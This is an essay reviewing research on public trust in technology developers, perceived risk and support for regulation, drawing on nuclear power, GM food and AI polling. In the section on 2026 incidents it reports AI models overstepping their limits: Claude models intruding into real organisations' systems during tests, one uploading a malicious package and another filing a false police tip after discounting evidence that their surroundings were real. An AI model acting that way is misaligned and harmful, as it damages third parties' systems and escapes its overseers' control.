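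Sjöberg explains the modest link by arguing that people doubt science as well as scientists. They can believe that the experts are honest and competent and still suspect that a technology has effects nobody has discovered yet. Sjöberg and Wester Herber (2008), in *Too much trust in (social) trust?*, tested this in two Swedish municipalities where engineers were investigating sites for spent nuclear fuel. Social trust mattered less than trust in science and technology itself, both to residents' perceived risk and to how they intended to vote in a possible local referendum on the fuel store. It also mattered less to both than perceived antagonism, the belief that the other side has opposing interests and goals.

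The finding about antagonism is a weaker objection to the trust account than it seems. Believing that a company's goals conflict with one's own is very close to believing that it doesn't share one's values, which counts as a lack of trust in the salient value similarity model. Doubts about science are a more serious objection. Someone might think that an AI developer is honest and highly skilled, yet doubt that anyone can predict what a much more powerful system will do. Trusting the developer more would do little to reassure that person.

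### Which causes which

Even a strong correlation would not show that distrust raises perceived risk, because a general feeling about a technology could produce both. People who dislike the idea of modified food may, for that reason, both rate it as dangerous and distrust its makers. Eiser, Miles and Frewer (2002) proposed this kind of account in *Trust, perceived risk and attitudes toward food technologies*. Researchers call it associationist, in contrast to a causal chain in which perceived risk follows from trust.

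A general feeling about a technology could produce a correlation between trust and perceived risk even if neither affects the other. Suppose that liking a technology has a correlation of 0.62 with trust in its makers and −0.62 with perceived risk. If trust and risk have no effect on each other, their expected correlation is the product of those figures, about −0.38, which is close to the −0.39 that Bullock and colleagues report for AI. More realistically, a general feeling might produce part of the correlation, in which case the true effect of trust would be smaller than the correlation suggests.

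If trust in a developer affects how risky its products seem, then earning more trust would make them seem less dangerous, and a scandal at the company would make them seem more dangerous. But if a general feeling about AI drives both trust and perceived risk, public fear could stay much the same whatever people learned about the company, as long as that feeling didn't change.

Poortinga and Pidgeon (2005), in *Trust in Risk Regulation*, compared the two accounts using three sets of data on British attitudes to genetically modified food. Their results favoured the associationist account. Trust in regulation appeared to reflect how acceptable people found the food, rather than cause it. People's feelings about the food explained much of the correlation among trust, perceived risk, perceived benefit and acceptance.

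In an earlier model that Siegrist fitted to data on gene technology, trust lowered perceived risk, which made people more willing to accept the technology. The two studies reached opposite conclusions about closely related subjects, and both relied on statistical models of what people said. Such a model can show that a causal explanation is compatible with the data, but a different explanation can often fit about as well.

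Experiments give better evidence because the researcher decides what each participant sees. In Frewer, Scholderer and Bredahl (2003), *Communicating about the Risks and Benefits of Genetically Modified Foods*, 1,405 consumers in Denmark, Germany, Italy and the United Kingdom gave their opinions of genetic modification in food production. They then read about modified beer or yoghurt. Some materials covered the specific product and others gave balanced, general information. The researchers attributed the text to an industry association, a consumer organisation or a government source, then asked participants about risk, benefit and trust in the source.

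The materials had little effect on attitudes, and participants' views of the source contributed very little to the change. Instead, their existing attitudes to modified food predicted how much they trusted the source. Frewer and colleagues concluded that trust was not driving perceived risk, and that people used their attitudes to infer a source's motives. For example, someone who already opposed modified food might see a favourable leaflet as a sign of bad motives.

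This is the most direct evidence against the causal chain, but the experiment varied who supplied the information, not who controlled the hazard. A consumer organisation can describe a modified yoghurt without having any say in how a company makes it. The materials also barely shifted people's opinions, which left little change for trust to explain. A closer test would describe the same product to everyone and randomly vary the record and apparent motives of the company responsible for its safety. AI would suit such an experiment because many people have no opinion of particular developers.

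Timing can also help separate cause from effect. Pauer and colleagues cite a study by Visschers and Siegrist, who measured trust in experts and decision-makers five months before the Fukushima nuclear accident in 2011. Those earlier answers predicted how people responded to the risk afterwards, so the accident cannot have produced the trust. But a long-standing dislike of nuclear power could have shaped both sets of answers.

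The link can also reverse. In some cases, including climate change, people who trust the authorities see more risk, apparently because they believe official warnings. The causation could also run the other way, since people who are already worried may trust the authorities for agreeing with them. The reversal means that distrust should raise perceived risk mainly when the manager is reassuring the public. AI developers also issue warnings, which people who distrust them might dismiss.

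In *Trust and Risk Perception*, a review of the field, Siegrist (2021) accepts that it remains unclear whether trust shapes attitudes to a technology or follows from them. He finds that most studies are surveys, which provide little evidence about cause, and he calls for experiments. He also finds that the importance of trust varies by hazard and by group. His acceptance that the question is open carries some weight because he helped to develop the view that trust comes first. Trust and attitudes can also influence each other. Someone who already dislikes AI may come to distrust its makers, and that distrust may then make the person more suspicious of the next product.

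### Evidence on AI

Two large studies from 2026 examine trust and risk in AI, but both measure trust in the technology more than trust in its developers. For *Beyond the machine*, Pickering, Hansen and Sunahara (2026) surveyed 1,040 people in the United Kingdom and 2,195 in Japan in November 2024. Asked "how much do you trust artificial intelligence?" on a scale from 1 to 7, respondents averaged 2.48 in the United Kingdom and 3.41 in Japan.

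People who agreed more strongly with the statement "AI scares me" trusted AI less. After Pickering and colleagues controlled for trust in institutions and other characteristics, each extra point of fear was associated with 0.23 points less trust in the United Kingdom and 0.11 points less in Japan. The most frightened respondents would therefore be expected to trust AI about 1.4 points less than the least frightened in the United Kingdom, and about 0.6 points less in Japan. The analysis uses fear to predict trust, which is the reverse of the causal chain from distrust to perceived risk. The researchers say their data cannot establish causation in either direction.

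The British results give some support to the idea that a general feeling about AI influences both fear and trust. When the researchers added a measure of optimism, which combined enthusiasm about AI, expected benefits and comfort with using it, the link between fear and trust shrank by about a third in Britain but only about a tenth in Japan. Expecting harm did not always go with distrust. Japanese workers who thought AI would replace their own job trusted it slightly more than others did, perhaps because the country is short of labour.

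In both countries, people who trusted their government, university scientists or other people in general were also more likely to trust AI. This fits the idea that people judge a technology partly by those who oversee it. However, the statistical models did not include trust in AI companies, so they cannot show whether distrust of a developer also carries over to AI.

Ding, Wu and Wang (2026), in *Beyond Risk Reduction*, studied trust and perceived risk in China. They collected 10,294 valid responses through face-to-face interviews between October 2024 and February 2025, then excluded people who answered "do not know" to key questions, which left 6,617. The excluded 36% probably included many of the people who knew least about AI and so would have the most reason to rely on trust.

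Ding and colleagues separated four kinds of trust in automated technology: a trusting stance, which is a general readiness to rely on such systems, and beliefs in the systems' competence, benevolence and integrity. People who believed in the systems' benevolence saw less risk in AI (a coefficient of −0.20), but those with a more trusting stance saw slightly more (+0.07). Belief in competence and in integrity had no clear link with perceived risk in the main analysis.

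The researchers call the combination of trust and alertness "vigilant trust". They suggest that people who are open to AI pay more attention to it, and so notice more of both its dangers and its benefits. Another possible explanation is that some people tend to agree with any statement an interviewer reads out, which would raise their scores for both trust and risk. Ding and colleagues checked for this kind of bias and considered a serious problem unlikely, but their test would detect only fairly severe bias. The positive link between trust and perceived risk is also small enough that a mild tendency to agree could account for it.

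The result for benevolence is closest to what research on older hazards would predict, because benevolence concerns good intentions. But the survey asked about the intentions of automated systems, and it is unclear whether respondents were thinking of the machines or the people who build them. This distinction matters even more for competence. In separate analyses of the best-known and least-known AI products, people who considered automated systems more competent saw more risk. A more capable AI system may be harder to control, but a developer that is better at controlling it should make it safer.

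## Why trust is lost faster than it is gained

Slovic's asymmetry principle holds that trust is easier to destroy than to create. If so, one bad accident could destroy more trust in an AI developer than years of uneventful work had built, and a company that people already distrust would struggle to recover. Later research supports a weaker version of the principle. Bad news often reduces trust more than good news raises it, but the difference depends on what people already believe about whoever manages the risk and on the kind of news.

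### Slovic's study of a nuclear plant

*Perceived risk, trust, and democracy* (Slovic, 1993) described a study in which 103 college students imagined living near a large nuclear power plant. They read 45 invented news items about its management, 26 favourable and 19 unfavourable. Some items were opposites, such as one saying that the plant kept good records of its operations and fuel shipments and another saying that its record keeping was poor. The students rated how much each item would raise or lower their trust in the plant's managers.

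Slovic originally reported only how many students chose the most extreme answers. Eiser and White later described a reanalysis that used all the answers, on a scale from −7 to +7. The unfavourable items averaged −4.73 and the favourable ones +3.07, so the students expected bad news to affect their trust about one and a half times as much as good news. They were predicting their reactions to a single headline, and nobody measured their trust before and after a real event.

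Falsified records damaged trust the most, followed by employees who were drunk on the job. The next three were the lack of an adequate emergency plan, a cover-up and an official who lied to the government. Three of the five most damaging items involved dishonesty. A serious accident that the staff brought under control reduced trust in the managers less than a refusal to let the public tour the plant.

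Among the favourable items, a local board with the power to close the plant raised trust most, ahead of managers who responded to any sign of trouble. A good safety record raised trust surprisingly little. Five years without problems ranked only in the middle, and a single year ranked near the bottom. Following the regulations ranked second to last, and giving money to local charities ranked last.

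The choice of items may account for some of the asymmetry. Falsifying safety records is an extreme act, and no good deed on the list is as extreme. Holding regular public hearings, for example, is just decent management. A fair comparison would need good and bad items that were equally unusual, which is hard to arrange because the public already expects a nuclear plant to be safe.

### Why bad news might count for more

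Slovic gave four reasons for the asymmetry, starting with visibility. An accident or a lie is a definite event that journalists can report, whereas safe operation gives them nothing specific to write about. They will cover an AI model that breaks into a company's network, but not one that handles millions of requests without causing harm.

Bad events also affect trust more than good ones once people hear about them. An honest manager and a dishonest one both keep accurate records on most days, so one more day of accurate records barely helps people tell them apart. A forged record helps much more, because an honest manager would hardly ever produce one. So people need many examples of good conduct before they call someone honest, but very few of bad conduct before they stop.

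Slovic's third reason is that people find bad news more believable. Siegrist and Cvetkovich tested this in 2001 with invented reports about a food colouring. On average, participants trusted reports that the colouring was harmful more than reports that it was safe.

Finally, distrust can prevent the experiences that would correct it. Someone who distrusts a nuclear plant is unlikely to tour it, and someone who distrusts an AI developer may never read its account of how it tests its models. Slovic saw conflict over risk as a side effect of participatory democracy rather than a result of public ignorance. He thought social and technological changes amplified this conflict by systematically destroying trust.

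*In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy* (2024), a paper on automated advice, suggests another explanation, which does not require people to be biased. A user who trusts a system expects its recommendations to be close to the truth, so a single bad miss contradicts that expectation. A user who distrusts the system expects erratic recommendations, and an accurate one does not contradict this because even an erratic system is sometimes right.

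*Interacting with fallible AI* (2025), another experiment with an AI system that made mistakes, found that people relied on the system as much as before once the errors stopped, but their stated trust did not recover in the same way. People may therefore return to using a product while their stated trust in it remains low.

### Incidents, policies and cover-ups

Some of Slovic's items described a single incident, such as an accident at a plant in another state, while others described a standing policy, such as careful selection and training of staff. Good policies raised trust by an average of 3.64 points, more than good incidents (2.50), but bad incidents lowered it by 5.10, more than bad policies (4.35). Eiser and White had expected policies to matter more in both cases because they cover many occasions.

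A follow-up study with 36 participants used items written for this comparison and a shorter scale, from −3 to +3. Bad incidents still lowered trust more (1.55 points) than good ones raised it (0.83). For policies, the asymmetry disappeared (1.68 and 1.69). The sample is too small to establish that good and bad policies have equal effects, but the result fits Slovic's point about visibility, because a good policy is as definite as a bad one, while a day without problems at a power plant barely counts as an event.

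In another experiment, 64 people judged nuclear managers who had to decide whether a situation was dangerous. The managers either acted on a real danger, correctly concluded that there was none, missed a real danger, or raised a false alarm. In half the cases, they were open with the public about what had happened.

Openness affected trust much more than whether the managers had been right, which made no significant difference overall. The average change in trust was +0.22 when managers were open and −0.80 when they were not. A false alarm that managers openly admitted raised trust even more than a correct warning did. Trust fell heavily only when managers missed a real danger and also concealed it. The loss was much smaller when they admitted such a mistake, even if the mistake had led to a toxic release.

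These results suggest that Slovic's worst items damaged trust so much partly because they combined a failure with deceit. The experiment covered only single events, though, and Eiser and White expect that a manager who repeatedly raises false alarms would eventually lose trust. They also found that people who read about one doctor's mistake trusted doctors in general somewhat less. An accident at one AI company could reduce trust in the others in the same way.

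### How prior beliefs change the asymmetry

Slovic tested his principle on nuclear power, which many people already disliked. Bad news about a nuclear plant could therefore affect trust more than good news either because people are more sensitive to bad news (negativity bias) or because they more readily accept news that fits their existing views (confirmatory bias).

In *New Information and Social Trust*, Cvetkovich, Siegrist and colleagues (2002) reported two surveys, one about nuclear power and one about the food industry. Good and bad news had different effects, but initial trust also mattered. People who distrusted an industry remained less trusting than others after both good and bad news. In the nuclear survey, distrustful people also considered bad news more informative than good news, and saw the good news as less positive than trusting people did.

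Poortinga and Pidgeon (2004), in *Trust, the Asymmetry Principle, and the Role of Prior Beliefs*, asked 396 people in Britain about events involving genetically modified food. Bad events had more effect than good ones across the whole sample, as Slovic would predict. But British opinion leaned against modified food, and when the researchers separated people by attitude, bad events had more effect only among those with intermediate views. People with clear views for or against the food interpreted events in line with those views.

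The asymmetry can reverse when people view an industry more favourably. Eiser and White describe an experiment that attributed the same 12 events either to nuclear power or to the pharmaceutical industry, which participants viewed less negatively. Bad events changed trust more than good ones in the nuclear version, but good events changed it more in the pharmaceutical version. Experiments on food additives gave similar results. Bad news about colourings had the larger effect only among people who already disliked them, and good news tended to have the larger effect for vitamins.

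People discount good news about a manager they distrust and bad news about one they trust. Yet a single large error by an automated adviser shakes the users who trust it most. The difference is probably that these users see the error themselves, whereas a newspaper reader can decide that the report is exaggerated or that the accident was an exception.

An experiment by Zhu, Yao and Jiang (2023), in *Vulnerability or resilience?*, also suggests that first-hand experience matters. In it, 138 Chinese students played a game with a partner they didn't know was a computer. A student could take a safe ¥10 or leave the decision to the partner, who would either split ¥30 equally or keep ¥22 and leave the student ¥8. After learning the partner's choice, the students rated their willingness to take the risk again on a scale from 1 to 9. A fair split raised their willingness by 0.40 points and a selfish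 one lowered it by 1.32, a difference of borderline statistical significance. When a lottery decided the split, the effects of good and bad outcomes did not differ significantly.

In a second experiment, 148 students read a description instead of having the experience themselves, and good and bad information had about equal effects. Most people learn about AI developers from descriptions, so the asymmetry could be weaker for them than for people harmed by a product. But Slovic's students also only read descriptions and reported a clear asymmetry, so the way people receive the information cannot be the whole explanation.

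For AI, undecided people are probably the most important group. Many Americans distrust AI companies in general but have no opinion of a particular one, and bad news still seems to affect undecided people more than good news does. A little-known developer may therefore lose more trust after its first widely reported accident than a famous one whose critics and admirers have already made up their minds.

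### How many good events offset one bad one

The number of good events needed to offset a bad one depends on how their effects combine. In Slovic's study, the average bad event lowers trust by 4.73 points and the average good event raises it by 3.07. If these effects simply add up, a bad event outweighs a good one by a factor of 1.54, so restoring trust takes two good events.

The table repeats this calculation with different figures. The first three rows use the averages from the nuclear study. The last two add an invented assumption that people who distrust a manager halve the weight they usually give good news, and people who trust the manager halve the weight of bad news.

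| Situation | Loss from one bad event | Gain from one good event | Loss divided by gain | Good events needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All items | 4.73 | 3.07 | 1.54 | 2 |
| Incidents only | 5.10 | 2.50 | 2.04 | 3 |
| A bad incident, then good policies | 5.10 | 3.64 | 1.40 | 2 |
| A distrustful person | 4.73 | 1.54 | 3.08 | 4 |
| A trusting person | 2.37 | 3.07 | 0.77 | 1 |

The same two headlines could therefore leave a trusting person with more confidence in a company and a distrustful person with less. Giving bad events more weight than good ones produces only a modest asymmetry, but visibility could have a much larger effect. If people hear about every bad event but only one good event in ten, a manager needs about 16 good events to offset an average bad one, even among listeners who neither trust nor distrust the manager.

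The numbers are only illustrative. Points on a rating scale may not add up in this way, and a fifth piece of good news probably raises trust less than the first. Eiser and White note that their experiments used single pieces of information, so the results don't show what happens when people hear several about the same manager.

### Modified food and Fukushima

Real events provide a harder test because people react to them over years. *Trust in Biotechnology Risk Managers* (James and Marks, 2006) uses European surveys of British confidence in the companies, universities and government bodies that developed or controlled biotechnology. These institutions all had a bad period. In 1996 the government admitted a possible link between "mad cow" disease and a fatal human illness, after years of saying that beef was safe. In 1998 a scientist said on television that genetically modified potatoes had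 harmed laboratory rats. In 1999 a study suggested that pollen from modified maize could kill monarch butterfly larvae.

Confidence fell from 40% in 1996 to 34% in 1999, as the asymmetry principle predicts. It then rose to 50% by 2002, a gain nearly three times as large as the loss over the same length of time. Trust recovered even though farmers learned in 2000 that they had unknowingly planted unapproved modified seed on up to 600 farms. News coverage had become more favourable after 1999, and no harm to human health had come to light. James and Marks think scientific knowledge may have made some people less susceptible to the bad news. The surveys could also reflect a broader change in the public mood.

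The accident at Japan's Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in March 2011 was far more serious. An earthquake and tsunami led to meltdowns in three reactors, and investigators later concluded that the plant's operator, the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), and its regulators could have prevented the disaster. *Public perceptions of climate change and energy futures* (Poortinga, Aoyagi and Pidgeon, 2013) compared national surveys from before and after the accident. The share of Japanese respondents who agreed that existing rules were sufficient to control nuclear power fell from 19% in January 2007 to 9% in July 2011.

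Trust was therefore already low, and it still fell by half. Fukushima may not explain the whole fall, because an earthquake had caused a leak of radioactive water at another TEPCO plant, Kashiwazaki-Kariwa, later in 2007. In *Examining Public Trust in Risk‐Managing Organizations After a Major Disaster*, Nakayachi (2015) compared Japanese surveys from 2008 and 2012, each of more than 1,100 people. Trust fell in the organisations that dealt with earthquakes and nuclear accidents, but it held steady or rose in those that dealt with many other hazards.

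British opinion of nuclear power hardly changed after the Fukushima accident in 2011. About a third of Britons viewed it favourably in 2005, 2010 and 2011, and the share who were very concerned about it fell from 16% in 2010 to 12% in 2011. The 2011 survey took place online and the earlier ones in people's homes, which may account for some of that fall. Trust in the British government's regulation of nuclear power had risen from 32% in 2005 to 41% in 2010, but nobody repeated the question after the accident. Poortinga and colleagues suggest that Britons told themselves that the accident's causes did not apply at home. Eiser had observed something similar in 1986, having surveyed people living near a British nuclear plant shortly before the Chernobyl disaster. Their opposition grew modestly afterwards, and their earlier attitudes still predicted their later ones well.

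Swiss opinion reacted more to the Fukushima accident and recovered slowly. In a yearly survey, worry about radioactive contamination rose from 5.1 in 2010 to 5.7 in 2011 on a scale from 1 to 10. Kristiansen, Bonfadelli and Kovic (2016), in *Risk Perception of Nuclear Energy After Fukushima*, found that attitudes to nuclear energy became only slightly more positive between 2012 and 2014. They also cite earlier work which found that Chernobyl changed opinion most in countries that received more fallout and where more people had been indifferent to nuclear power. This agrees with the finding that bad news affects undecided people more.

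However, worry and acceptance are different from trust, since people can withdraw their support from a technology without thinking any worse of those who manage it. Bearth and Siegrist (2022), in *The Social Amplification of Risk Framework*, argue that acceptance of nuclear power fell in Europe mostly because people saw less benefit in it after politicians promised clean and affordable alternatives.

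People can also support nuclear power again without forgiving the companies that run it. After the Fukushima accident, it took about twelve years for a majority of respondents in the Asahi newspaper's annual poll to favour restarting Japan's reactors. World Nuclear News' *Poll finds record support for Japanese reactor restarts* puts that majority at 51% and mentions rising energy costs after Russia's invasion of Ukraine as one influence. TEPCO, which ran the Fukushima plant, did not restart a reactor until January 2026, at Kashiwazaki-Kariwa, according to the American Nuclear Society's *New PM, restarts, ongoing cleanup on 15th anniversary of Fukushima accident* (2026). Jiji Press' *Over 60 Pct Negative about Restart of Kashiwazaki-Kariwa Nuclear Plant* (2025) reports that two months earlier, 61% of people living within 30 kilometres of that plant said the conditions for a restart were not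 in place. Critics quoted by DW blamed strong distrust of TEPCO. The local and national polls asked different questions, and people near a plant have more to fear from it, but the company's reputation seems to have recovered more slowly than support for nuclear power.

### The AI incidents of 2026

Between 30 July and 9 September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four cases in which its Claude models had broken into other organisations' computer systems during cybersecurity tests. The testers had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected the models to the internet. One model uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic concluded in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly, but it found no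 attempt at concealment. Meta and Google also confirmed that their models had entered real companies' systems during tests.

On 9 October Anthropic reported that Claude models had taken other unintended actions on real websites. In July one of them submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. The police marked the tip as spam, so it did little harm, but they called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable", according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026).

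The polls do not show the clear loss of trust that the asymmetry principle would predict. The Decoder reports that 55% of Americans told Quinnipiac University in March that AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives, up from 44% in April 2025. In late September, after all four intrusions had become public, Quinnipiac put the figure at 53%. With samples of 1,397 and 1,202 people, chance alone could produce a difference of up to about five points. The polls therefore rule out a large rise in pessimism between March and September, but not a rise of two or three points.

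Opinion had worsened before the incidents. Gallup's annual survey with Bentley University came out the day before Anthropic's first disclosure. Semafor's *Americans see AI more negatively, poll finds* reports that nearly four in ten adults in that survey thought AI did more harm than good, up from 31% a year earlier. A pollster who compared only 2025 with late 2026 could easily blame the intrusions for a change that came before them.

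Opinion of AI then seems to have improved. Navigator Research's *Americans Are Divided on AI but Few Approve of Trump’s Handling* (2026) found that 46% of Americans viewed AI favourably and 45% unfavourably between 1 and 5 October, compared with 42% and 51% in September. The survey cannot show the effect of the police tip, because it ended four days before Anthropic reported the tip.

Navigator's figures could also reflect a brief loss of trust. Net favourability towards AI among Republicans was +17 in December 2025, −1 in September and +15 in October. Among men aged 55 and over, it went from +10 to −10 to +12. Subgroup figures are imprecise, and other events may also have affected opinion. Several leaders of AI companies called for slower development in September, and President Trump then hosted a summit with technology executives, which may have encouraged Republicans in particular. But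 if the incidents contributed to the September low, opinion recovered in about a month, much faster than Slovic's account would suggest.

A floor effect could hide a loss of trust. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 45% of Americans had no trust at all in the leaders of AI companies, so they could not report less after another incident. But this can explain only part of the result. Trust in Japan's nuclear rules was even lower before Fukushima and still fell by half. A similar fall in the share of Americans with at least some trust in AI leaders, which was 24% in September, would have been easy to see if Quinnipiac had published an earlier figure. Answers to the harm question could have shifted even more, since nearly half the public had not said in March that AI would do more harm than good.

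Low attention is a more convincing explanation. Although 83% of Navigator's respondents were hearing news about AI, 83% were unfamiliar with Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and 65% with OpenAI's Sam Altman. An intrusion during a test is a technical event with few identifiable victims, and someone who half-follows the news may not connect it with a particular company. The incidents were also much smaller than Fukushima, so the muted reaction to them is a poor guide to how people would respond if an AI accident killed someone.

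Anthropic may also have limited the damage by disclosing the intrusions itself. In Eiser and White's experiments, managers who admitted a failure lost much less trust than those who hid it. The police tip is a less clear case because it was discovered after a two-month delay, which people could see as either carelessness or concealment.

The polls' main weakness as a test is that they measured opinions of AI rather than of its makers, whom people can distrust while still finding chatbots useful. Americans are also less likely to worry about AI agents acting on their own than about people misusing AI. In September, 33% said autonomous agents concerned them more, while 52% chose people who use AI to do harm. The polls provide fairly good evidence that the incidents did not turn many Americans against AI, but very little evidence about how the incidents affected trust in Anthropic.

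## How distrust affects support for oversight

Distrust of AI developers could lead people to want more oversight in two ways. The direct way doesn't require much fear of the technology. Most people who want restaurant kitchens inspected don't think eating out is dangerous, but they can't see into the kitchen and know the owner can save money by cutting corners. Someone who feels the same about an AI company may want outside tests and penalties because they don't expect anyone else to restrain it.

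Distrust of a company indirectly increases support for oversight by making its products seem more dangerous. People want stricter rules for things that seem dangerous, whoever makes them.

If distrust increases support for rules mainly directly, rather than by making AI seem more dangerous, a company that earned the public's trust would face weaker demand for rules even if people still thought its models were dangerous. If distrust works mainly through perceived risk, people could want fewer rules once the technology looked safe, even if they still distrusted the company. The source of people's concern may also affect which rules they want. People who distrust a company have reason to want someone else to check its work, while people who think the technology is dangerous have reason to want everyone who builds it to slow down or stop.

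### Trust in companies and support for slowing AI

In older industries, distrust tends to go with support for rules. In *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds*, Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues (2025) cite studies in which people with less trust in industry were more willing to restrict fossil fuels, and people who distrusted businesses favoured more punitive environmental policies. To see whether the same holds for AI, they analysed a survey of 1,099 US adults conducted from May to July 2023.

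The measure of trust in AI companies averages three answers: how much people trust the companies, whether they trust the creators of large language models to put safety over profits, and whether they trust an AI's creators to control all its current and future versions. It therefore combines trust in motives with trust in competence. The measure of perceived risk averages agreement with four statements: that AI is likely to cause human extinction, that it may harm the respondent, that it may harm people in the United States, and that it may harm future generations.

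The researchers used these answers to predict support for slowing AI development through public campaigns and government regulation. They also predicted support for banning AI smarter than humans, the data centres large enough to train it, and sentient AI. Average support was 4.8 out of 7 for slowing and 4.7 for bans, somewhat above the midpoint of 4.

The table shows how much support changes, in standard deviations, when one factor increases by one standard deviation and the others stay the same. The analysis also controls for age, gender, income, education, ethnicity, political views and exposure to AI.

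| | Slowing AI, risk left out | Slowing AI, risk included | Bans, risk left out | Bans, risk included |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in AI companies | −0.27 | −0.14 | −0.11 | +0.05 (not significant) |
| Trust in AI technology | −0.37 | −0.18 | −0.39 | −0.16 |
| Trust in government | +0.23 | +0.16 | +0.20 | +0.12 |
| Perceived risk | | +0.49 | | +0.59 |
| Variation explained | 28% | 46% | 20% | 46% |

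People who trusted AI companies less were more likely to support both a slowdown in AI and bans. Once the researchers accounted for perceived risk, the link between trust and support for a slowdown weakened by about half, and the link with support for bans disappeared.

The published figures imply that one standard deviation more trust in companies goes with about 0.27 standard deviations less perceived risk, other things equal. Multiplying that by 0.49 gives 0.13 less support for slowing AI, which is the difference between −0.27 and −0.14. Multiplying it by 0.59 gives 0.16 less support for bans, which is the difference between −0.11 and +0.05. If distrust raises perceived risk and perceived risk raises support, then perceived risk accounts for about half of the link between distrust and support for slowing AI, and all of the link between distrust and support for bans.

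A ban on AI smarter than humans would stop honest and dishonest companies alike, so people have reason to judge it by how dangerous they think the technology is. A slowdown leaves the same companies in charge of the work, so how much people trust them still matters.

However, the same shrinkage could appear if trust had no effect and fear of AI led people both to distrust its developers and to want it slowed. The calculation therefore does not settle the older dispute over whether distrust raises perceived risk. Bullock and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot test causation with their data.

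The link between perceived risk and support for bans may also look stronger than it is. Agreeing that AI is likely to cause human extinction is close to agreeing that AI smarter than humans should be illegal. And because both measures use only agree-or-disagree statements, people who tend to agree with any statement would score high on both. This is less of a problem for the measure of support for slowing AI, because one of its three statements opposes regulation.

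People who trust AI companies also tend to trust the technology, with a correlation of 0.67 between the two. Because the two kinds of trust are hard to separate, an analysis that includes both may understate the importance of either. Taken alone, trust in companies has a correlation of −0.41 with support for slowing AI and −0.26 with support for bans.

### Conflicting evidence from seven countries

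A larger and more recent survey finds no such link. In December 2025, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States. Respondents' average agreement that AI requires regulation was 5.28 out of 7, with country averages ranging from 4.77 in India to 5.59 in China.

Perceived risk again predicted support for regulation. People who saw AI as more of a risk than an opportunity scored 0.63 points higher on support than those who saw it as more of an opportunity, after the researchers controlled for country, age, education and other characteristics. But people with high trust in technology companies scored 0.13 points higher than people with low trust. If distrust increased support for regulation, they should have scored lower.

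The difference of 0.13 is uncertain because it is about 1.7 times its standard error, below the usual threshold of about 2, although the paper's table marks it with a star. In a second analysis, which counted only whether people agreed that AI requires regulation, high trust was associated with about 30% higher odds of agreeing, and that result passes the threshold. Lundgren and Tallberg conclude that trust in technology firms has no significant association with support, and their data show no sign that distrust increases it.

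Trust and perceived risk had similar correlations in the two surveys, −0.39 in 2023 and −0.37 in 2025. Perceived risk had a correlation of 0.60 with support for slowing AI in the 2023 survey, but only 0.11 with support for regulation in the 2025 survey. If distrust affected support only by raising perceived risk, the expected correlation between trust and support would be about −0.23 in 2023 (−0.39 × 0.60) and −0.04 in 2025 (−0.37 × 0.11). Almost any opposing influence could cancel out an effect as small as the one expected in 2025.

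The difference is probably due mainly to the wording of the questions. "Regulation" can mean anything from a ban to a labelling rule or a standard that companies write themselves. Someone who trusts AI companies can easily agree that AI requires regulation, especially when some of those companies have proposed rules for their own industry. The same person has much more reason to oppose a slowdown. Agreement may also partly reflect a belief that AI is important. People who saw AI as neither a risk nor an opportunity supported regulation less than people who saw it mainly as an opportunity.

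The surveys also differed in the companies they covered. Bullock and colleagues asked about trust in AI developers and their attention to safety, while Lundgren and Tallberg asked about confidence in "technology companies", which could include a phone maker or an online shop.

Lundgren and Tallberg give a single estimate for all seven countries, so a link among Americans could disappear in the average. They compare people within the same country, however, so their result does not simply reflect countries such as China having both high trust and high support. The link may also have weakened since 2023, but only a repeat of the earlier questions could show that.

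Near-universal support could also hide an effect of distrust, because if almost everyone wants a rule, distrustful people can't want it much more often than anyone else. For example, Vigers and Lall report in *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security*, based on a Gallup survey, that 80% of US adults want the government to maintain rules for AI safety and data security even if AI develops more slowly. Only 9% want the fastest possible development even if that means fewer rules. Among those who favour rules, 30% trust AI to make fair and unbiased decisions, compared with 56% of those who favour speed.

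The same figures imply that large majorities of both groups want to maintain the rules, about 77% of people who trust AI and 81% of everyone else. People who trust AI are more likely to prefer speed, but they are still a small minority, at about 16% compared with 6% of the rest.

This explanation works less well for the seven-country survey, where support was high but far from unanimous. Answers there varied about as much as answers about slowing AI did in 2023 (standard deviations of 1.63 and 1.56), so distrust could still have made a difference.

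A 2018 survey of 2,000 Americans also found a smaller role for trust than research on older technologies had suggested. Zhang and Dafoe's *U.S. Public Opinion on the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2020) reports that trust in various organisations to develop AI responsibly did not predict support for developing it. But supporting a technology is different from opposing rules for it, and the survey took place years before most people had used a chatbot.

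*Ahead of the Midterms, Most Americans Want More Regulation of AI* (2026), an article by researchers at the University of Southern California, describes distrust of big technology companies as a "key predictor" of wanting regulation. In their October poll of 2,980 Americans, 71% did not trust these companies at all to do what is best for society when developing data centres, and 78% said the government was doing too little to regulate data centres. But the article reports no statistical model and does not compare the views of distrustful people with those of everyone else.

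Those two percentages are compatible with almost any relationship between distrust and support for regulation. If all the distrustful people wanted more regulation, only 24% of the others would. If all the others wanted it, 69% of the distrustful people would, so distrust would be associated with less support. According to the article, Republicans and daily AI users are slightly less negative about the companies. Republicans are also less likely than Democrats to say that the government does too little to regulate AI (68% against 86%). This fits the claim, but it's weak evidence about distrust because the parties disagree about regulation in general.

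### Distrust and the choice of rule-maker

Distrust seems to have a clearer effect on who people want to make the rules. Lundgren and Tallberg tested this with an experiment in which each participant compared nine pairs of imaginary proposals for regulating AI in the workplace, policing and warfare. Each proposal was meant to promote either people's safety or technological innovation, was written by either government authorities or technology firms, and applied either nationally or internationally. These features varied at random, so participants' choices show how much each one mattered.

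Giving a proposal a safety purpose rather than an innovation purpose made it about 12.5 percentage points more likely to win. Having technology firms rather than government authorities write it made it 2.9 points less likely to win. People with low trust in technology companies preferred government-written proposals more strongly than people with high trust, who still preferred them slightly.

This fits the direct path, since a person who thinks companies won't restrain themselves has little use for rules those companies write. However, the researchers randomised the proposals, not people's trust, so other differences between trusting and distrustful people could explain the result. They also did not plan this comparison in advance and describe it as exploratory.

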